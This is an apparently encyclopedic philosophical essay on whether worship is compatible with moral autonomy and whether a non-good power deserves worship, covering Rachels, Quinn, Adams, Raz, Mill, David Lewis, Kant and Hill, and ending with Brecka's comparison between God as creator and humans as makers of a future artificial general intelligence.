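Quinn first points out that God might never command anything that an autonomous person's conscience would reject. Rachels might answer that a believer who consults her own moral sense before obeying has made her obedience conditional, so she is not truly worshipping. Quinn replies that this confuses a moral condition on obeying God with a condition on believing that a command came from God. A soldier who carries out only the orders he likes is disobedient, but one who checks the signature on an order before carrying it out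 may be perfectly obedient.

Quinn adds that theists can deny that a morally perfect God could command people to give up their autonomy.

Quinn still thinks that someone could have good reason to believe both that an act is wrong and that God has commanded it, as Abraham seems to have had. One solution is to deny that the command comes from God. Quinn cites a passage in which Kant takes this view of Abraham, arguing that a father can be certain that he ought not to kill his good son, but could never be certain that the voice telling him to do it was God's, even if it came from the sky. The other solution is to accept that the command is God's and conclude that the act is not wrong. If a believer decides that her sense of its wrongness is mistaken, Quinn thinks she acts autonomously, because she has weighed the matter within her own way of thinking.

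*Worship and Moral Autonomy* contrasts Quinn's reply, which it takes to rely on the claim that a perfectly good being cannot command something the recipient has good reason to think wrong, with Oakes's reply. Oakes relies on the claim that such a being cannot command what is wrong. Quinn's claim is much more useful for protecting autonomy because it concerns what the believer has reason to think, but it is harder to defend. A good parent sometimes insists on a painful injection that a small child has every reason to think cruel. Theists could say that a perfect God would always find a way to explain himself, but many believe that he often does not.

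Quinn's distinction between the two conditions is correct, but it makes less difference with God than with the soldier. A soldier can check the signature without reading the order. But a believer who rejects a command because of what it tells her to do will never carry out an order she firmly judges wrong. Her nominally unconditional obedience is therefore never tested, and in practice it is hard to distinguish from obeying only when she agrees.

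The second solution does allow God's command to overrule her, so Quinn has to say how far this can go. *Worship and Moral Autonomy* suggests that he might allow some moral beliefs, such as the belief that gratuitous cruelty is wrong, to be so secure that no evidence of a divine command could dislodge them. This seems to be his best answer, because a sufficiently impressive series of miracles could persuade a believer with no secure moral beliefs to do anything, but if all her moral beliefs were secure, she could never learn from God that she had been wrong.

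Quinn later came to think that the conflict might be deeper. In 1986 he argued that a person could justifiably believe that she had conflicting religious and moral obligations, neither of which overrode the other. But he said that if he ever seemed to be in that position himself, he would conclude that the command was not from God. He wondered whether this was because he was the product of "an incredulous culture". According to Roberts, Quinn thought he might need grace to imagine such a conflict actually occurring.

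### Coulter on possible worlds and arbitrary choices

Coulter (1989), in *Moral Autonomy and Divine Commands*, points out that, on Rachels's argument, if human beings are autonomous, nobody can ever be obligated to do something simply because God or anyone else commanded it. It would then be impossible for autonomous people to exist alongside a being worthy of worship.

Because Rachels's claim is about what is possible, a single coherent counterexample would refute it, even an imaginary one. Coulter admits that his own thesis would fail if a divine command theory had to be true in all possible worlds to be true in any, but he sees no reason to require this. He also quotes Kant's principle that the will is subject to the moral law only because it can regard itself as the author of that law. Under that principle, a divine command would have to be one that the believer's own reason could endorse.

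A command that decides between equally good options seems to meet this standard. Coulter notes that arbitrary choices are not always irrational. It is rational for an ass midway between two equally delicious haystacks to pick either one, and irrational for it to starve. If a community could rest equally well on Saturday or Sunday, and God tells it to rest on Saturday, the command gives its members a reason to prefer Saturday that they lacked before. Each person can approve, on reflection, of letting a good God make such a choice, so the command creates an obligation without replacing anyone's judgment.

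The example of the rest day is a counterexample to the claim that a command can never create an obligation for an autonomous person. But it works only where people already think every option is permissible. A promise of unconditional obedience also covers commands to do what seems wrong, and the example does not show that those commands can create obligations.

### Corrupt conscience and the voice of God

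Some theologians, following Augustine, say that human conscience is too corrupt to judge God's commands. They argue that people mistake their own arrogance for conscientiousness and so should trust God instead. Rachels replies that this view is self-defeating. To know that her conscience is corrupt, a person would have to know that morality requires something her conscience does not reveal, which on this view she cannot know by her own judgment. If she says that she learned it from God's revelation, she has still judged for herself that whatever this being requires is right.

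The first part of this reply is too quick, because a person can have reason to distrust her conscience without relying on the moral knowledge she is supposed to lack. She can know that her two clocks disagree without knowing the time. Similarly, if she notices that her moral opinions nearly always favour her own interests, or that she condemns in others what she excuses in herself, she has good reason for distrust even if she can't say which opinions are wrong.

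The second part is more successful. Someone who hands her conscience over to an authority has to use that conscience to choose the authority. The more corrupt her conscience is, the more likely she is to choose badly. An arrogant person, for example, may well prefer a god who shares her enemies. The Augustinian view gives people reason to be humble and to check their judgments against other people's, but it cannot justify relying completely on one judgment about whom to obey.

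Other philosophers have held that conscience is God's voice, whether or not people know it, so anyone who follows her conscience is also obeying God and there is no conflict. Rachels objects that God would then be tricking people by letting them think they governed themselves while he controlled their thoughts. He adds a version of the argument from Plato's *Euthyphro*. If God uses conscience to inform people of what is right, they could have discovered it without him. If he is only giving them arbitrary orders, conscience is a sham, because people who act on conscience believe that their actions are right, not just ordered.

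Rachels's charge of trickery depends on how God is supposed to speak. The charge would be fair if God put each moral thought into people's heads. But when a teacher trains a child to do arithmetic, the answers the child later works out are her own. Likewise, if God gave people the ability to see what is right and left them to use it, they would govern themselves even though they owed him the ability. Rachels is right that "God's voice" would then add nothing to what they learned from conscience. But it would change how a believer understood the moral law she found there, since she could regard it as God's and still recognise it as her own.

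### Adams on theonomy

This is roughly what the German-American theologian Paul Tillich meant by *theonomy*, from the Greek words for "god" and "law". First Things' *Why Wait for the Kingdom?* summarises the three kinds of ethics he distinguished: heteronomous ethics makes people submit to alien rules, autonomous ethics makes each individual a law to himself, and theonomous ethics means "living in God and to God". Tillich thought that in a theonomous life the higher law is also a person's own innermost law, because her being is rooted in God. His theonomy is unrelated to the modern movement of the same name.

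Robert Adams used the idea of theonomy to answer the autonomy objection in *Autonomy and theological ethics* (1979). On his account, a theonomous person regards her moral principles as given to her by God and follows them partly out of love for him. She also values them for their own sake, so they are the principles she would give herself if she were making the moral law. For example, she helps a neighbour because she loves God and also because she loves the neighbour, whom God loves.

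Adams's account removes one of Kant's worries about religious ethics. Kant thought that a person who acts out of fear or desire is not acting autonomously, and Jeffrie Murphy suspects that Kant opposed divine command theories because he assumed that believers obey out of fear. A theonomous person need not be afraid, and her obedience is not servile, since she does only what she would want to do anyway.

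But theonomy describes a person whose principles already agree with God's, while Rachels asks what a worshipper should do when they don't. If God appears to order something she finds abhorrent, she cannot obey it as a principle she would give herself. She is then no longer theonomous on that point, and must either obey an alien command or rely on her own judgment.

Adams's later work suggests that a believer should rely on her own judgment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 1999 that believers remain responsible for understanding and applying God's commands correctly, and for questioning their own ideas about what God has commanded. They also have to rely on their own judgment that God is good. For Adams, an act is wrong because it is contrary to the commands of a *loving* God, so an order to be cruel for cruelty's sake would lack the authority that makes commands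 binding. In the case of Abraham, he favoured Kant's solution, that God does not command the sacrifice of Isaac. Quinn (2002) replied that Adams had not shown this to be better than the solution associated with Søren Kierkegaard, on which God does give the command and Abraham is not wrong to obey.

This disagreement about Abraham concerns whether a loving God could give such a command, so it gives Adams no reason to accept unconditional obedience. His theonomous believer can be fully devoted to God and still refuse an order by deciding that God did not give it. In *Human Autonomy and Theological Ethics*, Adams (2016) argues that some forms of autonomy are virtues that people have good reason to aspire to, and that these forms need not conflict with theological ethics. If he is right, autonomy is partly a matter of character, so a believer can have more or less of it and would not lose it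 all by deferring to God once.

### Experts and legitimate authority

Everyone defers to experts, and someone who refused would have mostly crude and unreliable beliefs. Choo argues that deferring to God is similar. On Ruloff's reconstruction, Choo's God knows every moral truth and believes no moral falsehood, so a worshipper who gives up a moral belief because God contradicts it is only recognising a supreme authority. Ruloff objects that people can check a mechanic's advice later or complain about him, but total submission to God rules out both.

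Ruloff has identified an important difference, but a perfect record would make checking less useful. If someone knew that an adviser was infallible, checking his advice would be pointless. But she would need some way to know this, just as people believe a mechanic is good partly because the cars he repairs keep running. If she stopped checking altogether, she could not discover that she had been wrong to think him infallible.

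The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who, as Jeffrie Murphy notes, also claimed to be following Kant, argued that no autonomous person could accept the authority of any state. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz rejected this conclusion in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz held that a person normally has legitimate authority over someone if she is more likely to do what she already has reason to do by following his directives than by deciding for herself. For example, an epidemiologist may know better than a traveller which vaccinations she needs to protect herself and other people. She then has reason to follow his instructions instead of weighing the risks again, and doing so serves her own purposes.

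On Raz's account, accepting an authority can be an exercise of reason. Power alone does not give someone authority on this account, because a tyrant's orders usually help the tyrant and not his subjects. An all-knowing and perfectly good God would seem to have wider authority than anyone else could, because people would almost always act better by following him.

Even this authority might have limits. Raz thought that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is a plausible example. Someone who married the ideal partner because an infallible adviser told her to might have missed part of what makes a marriage valuable. Raz's account also fits divine command theory less well than it fits the view that God knows what people already ought to do and tells them, because divine command theorists think that God's commands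 create new moral obligations.

Raz also distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, the total may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they redo the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that it is wrong, although the error may be tiny. Raz did not say whether a clear mistake releases people from an authority's directive, but his distinction shows how such a limit could work. A person could notice that an order was clearly wrong without reconsidering all the reasons for and against it, so she could defer in most cases and still refuse clearly wrong orders.

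Deferring often, or about many subjects, differs only in degree from deferring occasionally. A new nurse may follow a senior colleague's instructions all day and be no less autonomous than a retired person who seeks advice once a year. Rachels's two prohibitions therefore deserve separate treatment. If he means that people give up moral agency just by making deference a general habit, he is probably wrong, provided they still notice when something is badly wrong.

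His second prohibition, against giving up a judgment one is reasonably confident in, is too strict as it stands, because a careful person may reasonably trust a better judge over herself. But deference becomes a different kind of thing when nothing could count as a reason to end it. Someone who sets a ship's autopilot for a long voyage is still in command as long as she can take back the wheel.

Ulysses acted autonomously when he told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until they were past the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. His case differs from a lifelong promise to obey a being in everything, because he knew what he would want when he heard the singing and why he would be wrong, and he set an end to the arrangement. Someone who makes the lifelong promise does not know what she will have to do, and she has not identified any time when her judgment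 will be worse than usual. Lasting deference also weakens the ability she would need to notice a mistake, because people who never make difficult moral decisions get worse at making them.

### An order to poison a well

Suppose a farmer has asked a retired judge for advice for thirty years. As far as she can tell, he has never been wrong, and several times he was right when she was sure he was mistaken. Then she receives a letter in his handwriting telling her to poison the well of a neighbouring village. It gives no reason and says there is no time to ask.

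The judge's record is evidence that the order is right, but the order is also a reason to doubt the judge. Suppose that before the letter arrived, she was 99 per cent sure that he was as good and wise as he seemed. A good and wise judge would be extremely unlikely to send such an order, so we can put the chance at one in a million. If he has gone mad, was never good or did not write the letter, the chance of receiving it is still small but much greater, say one in a thousand. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of receiving the letter gives roughly one in a million for the good judge and one in a hundred thousand for the other explanation, which is about ten times greater. Her confidence that the order comes from a good and wise judge should therefore fall from 99 per cent to about 9 per cent.

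The figures are invented, and different ones would give a different result. If she had started out 99.99 per cent sure, she would still be about 91 per cent sure after reading the letter. But thirty years of ordinary advice can hardly justify so much confidence about an extraordinary order, because a man who planned to betray her once would have given her the same good advice until then. Even if she were 91 per cent sure, there would be one chance in eleven that she was about to poison a village for no good reason.

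If she owed the judge the total submission that Ruloff describes, she would have to poison the well at once. Oakes's argument implies that the order is right if the judge is perfect, but it doesn't help her find out whether he is. Rachels would tell her to refuse. She could have followed the judge blindly about a complicated will, but she needs no help to see that poisoning people is wrong. Ruloff would point out that ordinary deference lets her demand an explanation, and the judge's refusal to give one is a further reason not to comply.

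Suppose a woman receives a letter, apparently from a judge she trusts, ordering her to poison a well. On Quinn's account, she has two options, as she would if the order seemed to come from God. She can conclude that the letter is not the judge's or that he is not what she thought, or she can conclude that poisoning the well is not wrong. She could reach either conclusion autonomously, so the requirement of autonomy does not settle what she should do. The evidence favours the first conclusion. On Raz's account, the judge had authority because following his advice helped her to act well, and she now has strong reason to think that following it would make her act very badly. Jeffrie Murphy would ask what her best moral reasons are. Nobody thinks that a judge's orders make acts right, so the letter can only be evidence, and it is much weaker than the evidence against poisoning a well.

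A believer may say that God is different, because his commands can make an act right and he cannot go mad, but the farmer would still have to be sure that the order came from God. A voice claiming to be God's is at least as easy to doubt as a familiar person's handwriting. If God is perfectly good, he is even less likely than the judge to have given such an order. Adams's theonomous believer would refuse on this ground, and so would Kant. A believer who follows Kierkegaard might obey, but she would be relying on her own judgment that the voice was God's, and people who disagreed with her would have only her word for it.

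Suppose the letter had explained that the villagers had moved out, that cholera had contaminated the well, and that the "poison" was chlorine to disinfect it. The farmer could then check whether the village was empty and whether the tin contained chlorine. If it did, she could treat the well with a clear conscience, even though she would still be taking the judge's word about the cholera.

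## Worship of a power that is not good

An order to poison a well counts against the goodness of whoever gave it. Some theologians have tried to defend God's goodness against such evidence by holding that it need not resemble human goodness. If they are right, a god could do things that would be monstrous in a human being and still deserve worship.

### Goodness in the human sense

Henry Mansel, an Anglican theologian, argued in lectures at Oxford in 1858 that finite minds cannot conceive an infinite being, so they cannot simply measure God's conduct by human standards of right and wrong. John Stuart Mill attacked him in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), a book about the Scottish philosopher whose theory of knowledge Mansel had adopted.

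Mill grants that God's goodness may be infinitely greater than ours but insists that infinite goodness must still be goodness. People say they cannot conceive infinite space, he points out, but nobody concludes that it might not be space. If "good" means something else when applied to God, people do not know what quality they are ascribing to him, so they cannot tell whether it deserves veneration. Like Geach, Mill thinks that nobody could trust a revelation from a being who might not be truthful in the ordinary sense.

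Mill imagines being convinced that an infinite being rules the world on principles that the highest human morality does not approve. He says he would bear his fate as best he could. But he would not call the being good, and he writes of it, "he shall not compel me to worship him".

Theists can still say that God has reasons for allowing suffering that nobody has thought of, provided that a good person would accept those reasons if she knew them. Someone who knew nothing about surgery might likewise think a surgeon cruel, but "good" means the same thing for surgeons as for nurses. Theists cannot say, however, that God's goodness might consist in what we call cruelty.

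In *God's Own Ethics* (2017), Mark Murphy gives "good" no special sense, but he denies that a perfect being must have the concern for others that we expect of good people. He distinguishes requiring reasons, which make it a mistake not to act unless something outweighs them, from justifying reasons, which make an act sensible without making it a mistake to do something else. The pleasure of a walk justifies going out, for example, but someone who stays at home for no particular reason has made no mistake.

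Human beings have reasons that require them to promote one another's welfare. Murphy argues that a perfect being's reasons to promote our welfare justify doing so but do not require it. The usual explanations of why people must care about each other rely on facts about people, such as their shared nature, that do not apply to God. A perfect being may love its creatures and help them, but it would be no less perfect if it did not. However, Murphy holds that such a being would never intend evil to a creature, though it might foresee evil and allow it.

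Murphy thinks a perfect being would be worthy of worship even if it did not look after its creatures, because its perfection would place it immeasurably above them. He distinguishes worship from allegiance, in which a person aligns her will with another's and adopts the other's purposes. In his view, God's perfection alone does not make him worthy of full allegiance, but he can become worthy of it by freely committing himself to his creatures, as Christians believe he has.

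Suppose a perfect being watches a child drown, although it could save her without effort and has no reason not to. On Murphy's account, it has made no mistake. Mill would say that such an indifferent mind is not the best he can conceive, and so lacks what would make it worthy of reverence. Murphy could answer that Mill is demanding a human virtue from a nonhuman being. They cannot settle this by appealing to perfection, since they disagree about whether perfection includes benevolence.

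Murphy's distinction between worship and allegiance gives Mill some support, however, because submission seems closer to allegiance than to admiration. If worship includes submission, a perfect but indifferent being might merit awe and admiration, but it would not merit full worship until it committed itself to its creatures' good.

A malicious being would not be worthy of worship on either Mill's view or Murphy's. Mill would refuse to call it good, and it would aim at harm, which Murphy's perfect being never does.

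### Worshipping a perpetrator

Someone who worshipped a malicious being would therefore be misjudging its worth. People misjudge poets and football managers in the same way without doing anything immoral. The American philosopher David Lewis thought that worshippers of an evil god would be doing something worse, and that many Christians might be among them.

In *Evil for Freedom's Sake?* (1993), Lewis called God an accessory to countless evil deeds, because God had ample warning and could have stopped them. The obvious hypothesis, he wrote, is that the Christian God is "some sort of devil", perhaps malicious or capricious, or perhaps a fanatical artist who cares only about the beauty of creation. But he did not press this against believers. He hoped for at least modest success for the free-will theodicy, which says God permits evil for the sake of human freedom, and he did not want a proof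 that every Christian he knew was either muddle-headed or a devil-worshipper.

By July 2000 Lewis was finding it harder to avoid that conclusion. In a letter to the philosopher Michael Tooley, which Stephanie Lewis published in Loewer and Schaffer's *A Companion to David Lewis* (2015), he called the usual debate about evil that God does not prevent "something of a sideshow". He thought the real problem, at least for Christians, was the evil they say God does himself. He died the following year, and Philip Kitcher turned his outline of the argument into the essay *Divine Evil* (2007).

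Lewis held that punishing insubordination with eternal torment in hell would be monstrously unjust, because the punishment would be out of all proportion to the crime. Even being disposed to punish people this way would be horrendously evil. A king who decrees that anyone who fails to bow will be tortured to death is cruel even if everyone bows and nobody suffers.

Lewis used the point about dispositions against universalists, who believe that nobody will be damned in the end. He suspected they meant that everyone would eventually give in. God would then keep his evil disposition but have no occasion to act on it. Other Christians say that eternal torment is a metaphor. Lewis answered that inflicting a state for which torment was an apt metaphor would be just as unjust.

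Others say that the damned choose to be alienated from God. Lewis, a self-described "contented atheist," replied that in his experience alienation from God is nothing like torment. He asked why God does not keep people out of it if it is so horrible. He thought God could do far more by gentle urging and luring, without taking away anyone's freedom.

Universalists can deny that God was ever disposed to torment anyone for ever. If he punishes people only to correct them, and stops when they have changed, he is unlike the king with his decree. The contented atheist may also be poor evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*, Christians typically think that a life without even an implicit experience of God would be a terrifying evil. They can say that Lewis was never wholly alienated from God, because he experienced God implicitly whenever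 he enjoyed his friends or his work. But this makes Lewis's other question more pressing, because it suggests that God can keep unbelievers content for a lifetime without forcing them to believe.

*The Justice and Goodness of Hell* (2011) uses Thomas Aquinas to answer Lewis. It distinguishes the objection that eternal punishment is unjust from the objection that God is a monster for creating beings who can be justly damned. Aquinas held that a punishment should last as long as the guilt does, however briefly the crime lasted. In his view, sinners who die without repenting remain turned away from God, so their guilt never ends.

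Aquinas is right that the length of a crime does not determine how long its punishment should last, since a murder may take only a moment. But his defence of eternal punishment depends on the claim that nobody can repent after death. If God could allow people to repent later and does not, he is partly responsible for the guilt that is supposed to justify punishing them for ever.

Lewis's objection applies to only one picture of the afterlife. *Divine Evil* describes another, in which nobody is judged and people simply discover who they are. Those whose greatest joy is adoring God go to live in his presence, while others go to places that suit their own ideals. Atheist philosophers might get an eternal seminar "of astonishing brilliance". Lewis's argument gives no reason against worshipping a god who arranged such an afterlife.

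### Admiring the worshippers

*Divine Evil* acknowledges that many Christians are compassionate and sincerely forgive their enemies, but argues that "they knowingly worship the perpetrator". They believe that God will send people they know, some of whom they love, to eternal agony. Out of pity, they urge others to believe, but this amounts to urging them to keep the perpetrator's rules, and so they accept those rules. They also think he will be right to torture those who break them. The essay concludes that they endorse the evil, which is bad enough even though they do no evil themselves.

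Lewis ended his letter to Tooley by saying that he wanted to go on wholeheartedly respecting and admiring some of his Christian friends, but could not see how he could. If worshippers share in an evil by endorsing the one who does it, people who admire the worshippers may seem to share in it too, though less directly.

People often admire someone in one respect and not in another. Suppose a postman visits the sick every weekend but keeps a portrait of a dictator over his fireplace. He knows about the dictator's prison camps and thinks they were justified. Nobody who knew this could admire him wholeheartedly, but they could still admire his visits. Conklin and Hassoun (2025), in *Worship and the problems of human evil and suffering*, give the example of Gandhi, who had many qualities worth emulating although he held some sexist views.

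Worship is harder than admiration to limit to particular qualities, because a person who worships God as perfectly just is praising everything he does, including his punishments. The argument for condemning God's worshippers is therefore stronger than the argument for condemning people who admire those worshippers. Lewis could have gone on admiring his friends' kindness and honesty, though with some reservation.

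Whether the charge of endorsement holds also depends on what a worshipper believes. The postman approves of the camps. Some Christians likewise approve of everlasting torment as what unbelievers deserve. Others do not believe in it, or hope that it will never happen. Still others believe in hell and are dismayed by it, but trust that God has some justification they cannot see. If Lewis is right, this last group is mistaken about what could be justified, but they praise God for his supposed justice, not his cruelty. They are more like someone who admires the dictator because she has wrongly convinced herself that he had no choice. Her error may be culpable, but it is not approval of what he did.

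### Suffering that God does not prevent

Conklin and Hassoun discuss an argument against worshipping God that does not depend on hell. Millions of people die every year from preventable causes related to poverty, and few if any of them seem to deserve it. If God could stop this and does not, contempt may seem a more fitting response than worship.

Conklin and Hassoun reply by comparing God's record with ours. Most people could also have prevented some of this suffering, and people inflict suffering directly as well. They hold that inflicting harm is generally worse than allowing it, and that people who do harm are more to blame than someone who is involved only through those people's choices. They compare God to the parent of a grown child who has done something terrible. They argue that if God's failures were a reason to reject him, ours would be a stronger reason to reject ourselves.

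On one view, to reject someone is to judge him worthless or beyond redemption. Supporters of this view think we should not reject ourselves, partly because psychologists have linked self-acceptance to better health, kinder treatment of others and a more accurate view of one's own faults. They conclude that we should not reject God either. They also think worship can help people acknowledge their limitations and forgive themselves, which gives at least some people some reason to worship.

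The comparison of blame is the weakest step. Conklin and Hassoun consider an adult who could easily stop a child from swallowing cyanide but refuses to. This adult seems worse than a child who gives cyanide to a friend. They answer that human beings are not like the child, because humans are usually fully responsible for what they do. But suppose the poisoner is a fully responsible adult, and a bystander could easily stop him. The poisoner is worse, but the bystander may still deserve contempt, and being less bad than a murderer does not make a being worthy of worship.

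The comparison also fits earthquakes and disease less well than war. Conklin and Hassoun note that people choose to live in dangerous places and make some disasters worse by changing the climate. They admit that this part of their argument is speculative.

Even if the comparison succeeded, it would support only accepting God, since people can accept themselves, faults and all, without worshipping themselves. Conklin and Hassoun defend the further step to worship mainly by appealing to its benefits. They anticipate the objection that this is like befriending a kidnapper so that he will be nicer, and reply that they do not recommend worship as a way of making God nicer. That is a fair answer, but the benefits are still like the demon's bribe, because people who became equally humble and self-forgiving by worshipping a cruel god would have the same reason to worship him. The benefits also vary,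 and Conklin and Hassoun cite research that found more depression and suicidal thoughts among LGBT young people in some religious settings.

Theists can reply more directly that God has a good reason for permitting the suffering. If he does, contempt for him would not be fitting, whatever human beings have done. But it is difficult to say what that reason might be, or to explain why nobody should expect to know it.

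### Giving thanks in the face of horror

Even if God had a good reason for allowing everything he allows, it might be wrong for people to praise him. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan grants that one day everything may make sense, and that a mother may even embrace the man who set his dogs on her child and join him in praising God's justice. Ivan wants no part in this. He says he does not reject God, but "most respectfully" returns his ticket.

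*The Ethical Problem of Evil* (Watts, 2024) uses Ivan to show that a successful justification of God would not answer every objection to religious life. Its main example comes from Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz. Levi described an old prisoner, Kuhn, who thanked God aloud because the guards had not chosen him for the gas chamber. Beppo, who was twenty, lay in the next bunk and knew that he would be gassed in two days. Levi wrote, "If I was God, I would spit at Kuhn's prayer."

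Watts builds a general argument from such cases. Watts argues that religious devotion, at least in Christianity, essentially involves expressing thankfulness, hope and trust in providence, and that anyone who expresses these attitudes in the face of horrendous evils fails to acknowledge the evil properly. She may deceive herself that the situation has redeeming features. She may also become so absorbed in her relationship with God that she loses sight of other people, as Levi thought Kuhn had. Unlike Lewis, who accused worshippers of endorsing an evil, Watts accuses them of refusing to face one, an objection that would apply even if God were perfectly good.

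Watts develops a reply from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who thought it was a mistake to sort the good things in life from the bad before deciding what to thank God for. His ideal believer thanks God whatever happens. She stops letting fortune and misfortune determine whether her life is good, but she does not tell herself that a wrong was really good, which Kierkegaard called pernicious and foolish talk. She also sees everyone as equally dependent on God, so she cannot give thanks, as Kuhn seemed to, for being better off than the man in the next bunk.

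Watts does not claim that this settles the matter. He asks what such a believer is giving thanks for, how her attitude differs from weary resignation, and whether it is more than a psychological trick for holding on to faith. He also says that he has no authority to judge whether real faith was possible in conditions like those Levi described, and that some Holocaust survivors have testified that it was.

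Another problem with unconditional gratitude is that it would suit a cruel god as well as a kind one, because it does not depend on anything God has done. Leibniz's complaint about empty praise therefore applies to it. The believer may not be deceiving herself, but her gratitude cannot be a response to God's goodness in particular.

Another reply draws on the Bible, where worshippers complain to God as well as give thanks. A congregation that recites the accusations against God in Psalm 44 is not ignoring suffering. This is a good answer to the charge of self-deception, but it would not satisfy Ivan Karamazov, who refuses to join any hymn that ends by praising God's justice.

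### Kneeling and servility

Lewis and Levi object to worship on behalf of those who suffer. Immanuel Kant thought that a worshipper could also wrong herself. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he treats servility as a violation of a person's duty to herself, and says that someone who makes himself a worm cannot complain when people step on him. Every human being, he argues, has a dignity that puts her on an equal footing with all others, so she should not flatter people, grovel to them or let them trample on her rights with impunity.

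Kant says that kneeling or prostrating oneself, even to show veneration for heavenly things, is contrary to human dignity. In his view, people who do it humble themselves before an idol of their own making, not before an ideal that their own reason presents to them.

Kant seems to read too much into kneeling. A man who kneels to propose marriage does not give up his dignity, and a courtier can be servile while standing. Whether kneeling is degrading depends on what the person means by it and believes about herself. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the American philosopher Thomas Hill gave a more precise account of what makes someone servile. One of his examples is a wife devoted to serving her husband. She wears the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants, moves house whenever he likes, and thinks this is a woman's proper role.

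Hill does not object to a wife serving her husband, since a person who knows her rights may defer out of love or for another good reason. She is servile if she does not understand that she has the same moral rights as he does, or if she understands this but cares too little about it.

Worship becomes servile when the worshipper thinks that the being she worships may treat her however it likes. By this standard, regarding God as far greater than oneself is not servile. Job regarded God as far above him and still insisted on his right to a hearing. Hobbes thought that irresistible power gives God the right to treat people however he likes. But a person's right not to be tortured plausibly depends on what she is, not on the strength of whoever threatens her, so a stronger torturer would still violate it.

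Hill was writing about human beings, who are moral equals, so a defender of self-abasement might say that his account does not apply to God. But Hill's point can survive without equality. A child has fewer rights than her parents, but once she is old enough to understand, she would still fail to respect herself if she thought they were entitled to beat her for fun.

### Idolatry

Kant called the object of the kneeler's worship an idol. The philosopher Mark Johnston made idolatry the central topic of *Saving God* (2009), and he thinks monotheists are in as much danger of it as anyone. Like Rachels, he treats "God" as something like a title, meaning the Highest One, so people do not worship God just by calling what they worship by that name. If a jealous and vengeful being who commanded massacres existed, it would be very powerful but not the Highest One, and worshipping it would be idolatry.

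On Johnston's view, a wicked creator would not be God, and anyone who worshipped it would be giving it what belongs only to the Highest One. This view also implies that people could worship an idol for a lifetime without knowing it, because they cannot tell from praying whether the one who hears them deserves that title.

Johnston also finds idolatry in people's motives for worship. They cultivate a god to get protection, success or a pleasant life after death, using religion to serve the self-centredness it ought to cure. On this view, some worship would be idolatrous even if addressed to a perfectly good being.

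Wanting favours from a being does not rule out revering it. A parent who prays for a sick child may also revere the being she asks, just as a patient can want a cure from a doctor and also admire him. The criticism that such worship is self-interested rather than reverent fits people who would transfer their devotion to any being that offered them more. Someone who worships a wicked power for its favours is likely to be one of them, since the power has nothing else to recommend it.

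### Bowing under threat

A person may have no choice about the outward acts of worship. In the Second Book of Kings, the Syrian general Naaman comes to believe in the God of Israel after the prophet Elisha cures his leprosy. But he must still accompany his king to the temple of another god, Rimmon, where the king leans on his arm and Naaman has to bow. He asks God to pardon him for this, and Elisha tells him to go in peace.

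Hobbes appeals to Naaman in *Leviathan* when he asks what Christians should do if their king forbids them to believe in Christ. He answers that the king cannot remove their belief, because belief does not follow commands. What a person says is only an outward gesture of obedience, and if a subject is compelled to make it, the act belongs to the sovereign.

Hobbes says that if a king threatens to kill an uneducated man unless he worships an idol, and the man detests the idol in his heart, he does well to obey, although he would do better if he had the courage to die. But Hobbes thinks a pastor who did the same would betray his calling, because other people look to him as a guide. Eleazar, the scribe whom Geach admired, faced a similar choice. Officials who were old friends offered to let him eat meat of his own and pretend it was the forbidden pork. He refused, because young people would think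 he had abandoned his religion at ninety.

A person faced with a wicked power that demands worship can worship it sincerely, comply outwardly, or refuse silently by staying on her feet and saying nothing. If she worships it sincerely, she is wrong about its worth and may be endorsing what it does. If she thinks it is entitled to mistreat her, she is also servile. If she knows of its victims and gives thanks for her own good fortune, Levi's complaint about Kuhn applies to her.

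Most of these objections do not apply to someone who merely complies. Her bow does not express reverence, so it cannot be unfitting in the way that false reverence is. Naaman did not endorse Rimmon by letting the king lean on his arm. She is also not servile in Hill's sense if she knows that the power has no right to her homage and bows only to save her life. Kant's objection would still apply if kneeling were degrading in itself, but that claim is the least convincing part of his view.

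The remaining objections concern the effects of complying. Onlookers may take her bow as a sign that the power deserves it, and a crowd that secretly despises a tyrant can look like one that adores him. This matters more for a bishop than for a prisoner everyone knows is under guard. The gestures may also change the person who makes them. For people who wanted to believe in God but could not, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal recommended starting by taking holy water and having masses said, because the habit would bring belief. Habitually bowing to a tyrant might likewise lead someone gradually to revere him, especially since, as Adams noted, it is hard to maintain an allegiance that one never expresses.

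Silent refusal avoids all these objections, but other people may suffer for it. In the Book of Esther, Mordecai will not bow to Haman, the Persian king's chief minister, and Haman responds by planning to kill every Jew in the empire. A person may be free to risk her own life for a gesture, but she needs a much stronger reason to risk other people's lives.

A power that could read minds would leave less room for Naaman's solution of bowing without reverence, because it could detect and punish anyone who only bowed. People would then have a strong reason to try to make themselves revere it, perhaps by Pascal's method. Mill's claim that such a being could not compel his worship may be too confident, because a sufficiently powerful being might produce reverence by altering his mind. That being would then be to blame for his worship.

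## Worthiness and a misaligned superintelligence

Philosophers have usually thought about creation from the creature's side, but humans may one day be creators themselves. *Creatures and creators* (Brecka, 2025) considers what would follow if they made artificial general intelligence, by which Brecka means future systems far beyond today's language models. Humans would have created a new kind of rational being, and they might also sustain it by running the computers it depended on. Brecka suggests that this is the closest humanity could come to God's position as creator.

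Brecka argues that if the machine were capable of worship but would not owe it to its makers, that would be some evidence that human beings do not owe God worship for having made them. Someone who is sure that humans do owe God worship for making them may have to accept that the machine should worship humanity. Brecka says the same about praise and gratitude. The comparison also bears on authority. One tradition, which Brecka tentatively traces to John Locke, bases God's right to command on something like ownership of what he made. On that view, the engineers would have a similar right to command the machine.

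Bayne and Nagasawa had compared God with parents, but engineers are a closer match, since parents do not design their children's minds. A theist can still point to differences. Engineers rearrange existing materials, whereas God is supposed to have made the materials too. Brecka also grants that humans, unlike God, are less than perfectly good, so someone who thinks that only a perfect creator deserves worship can agree that the machine would owe its makers none. Brecka's argument is therefore strongest against the view that creating someone is enough by itself to deserve worship.

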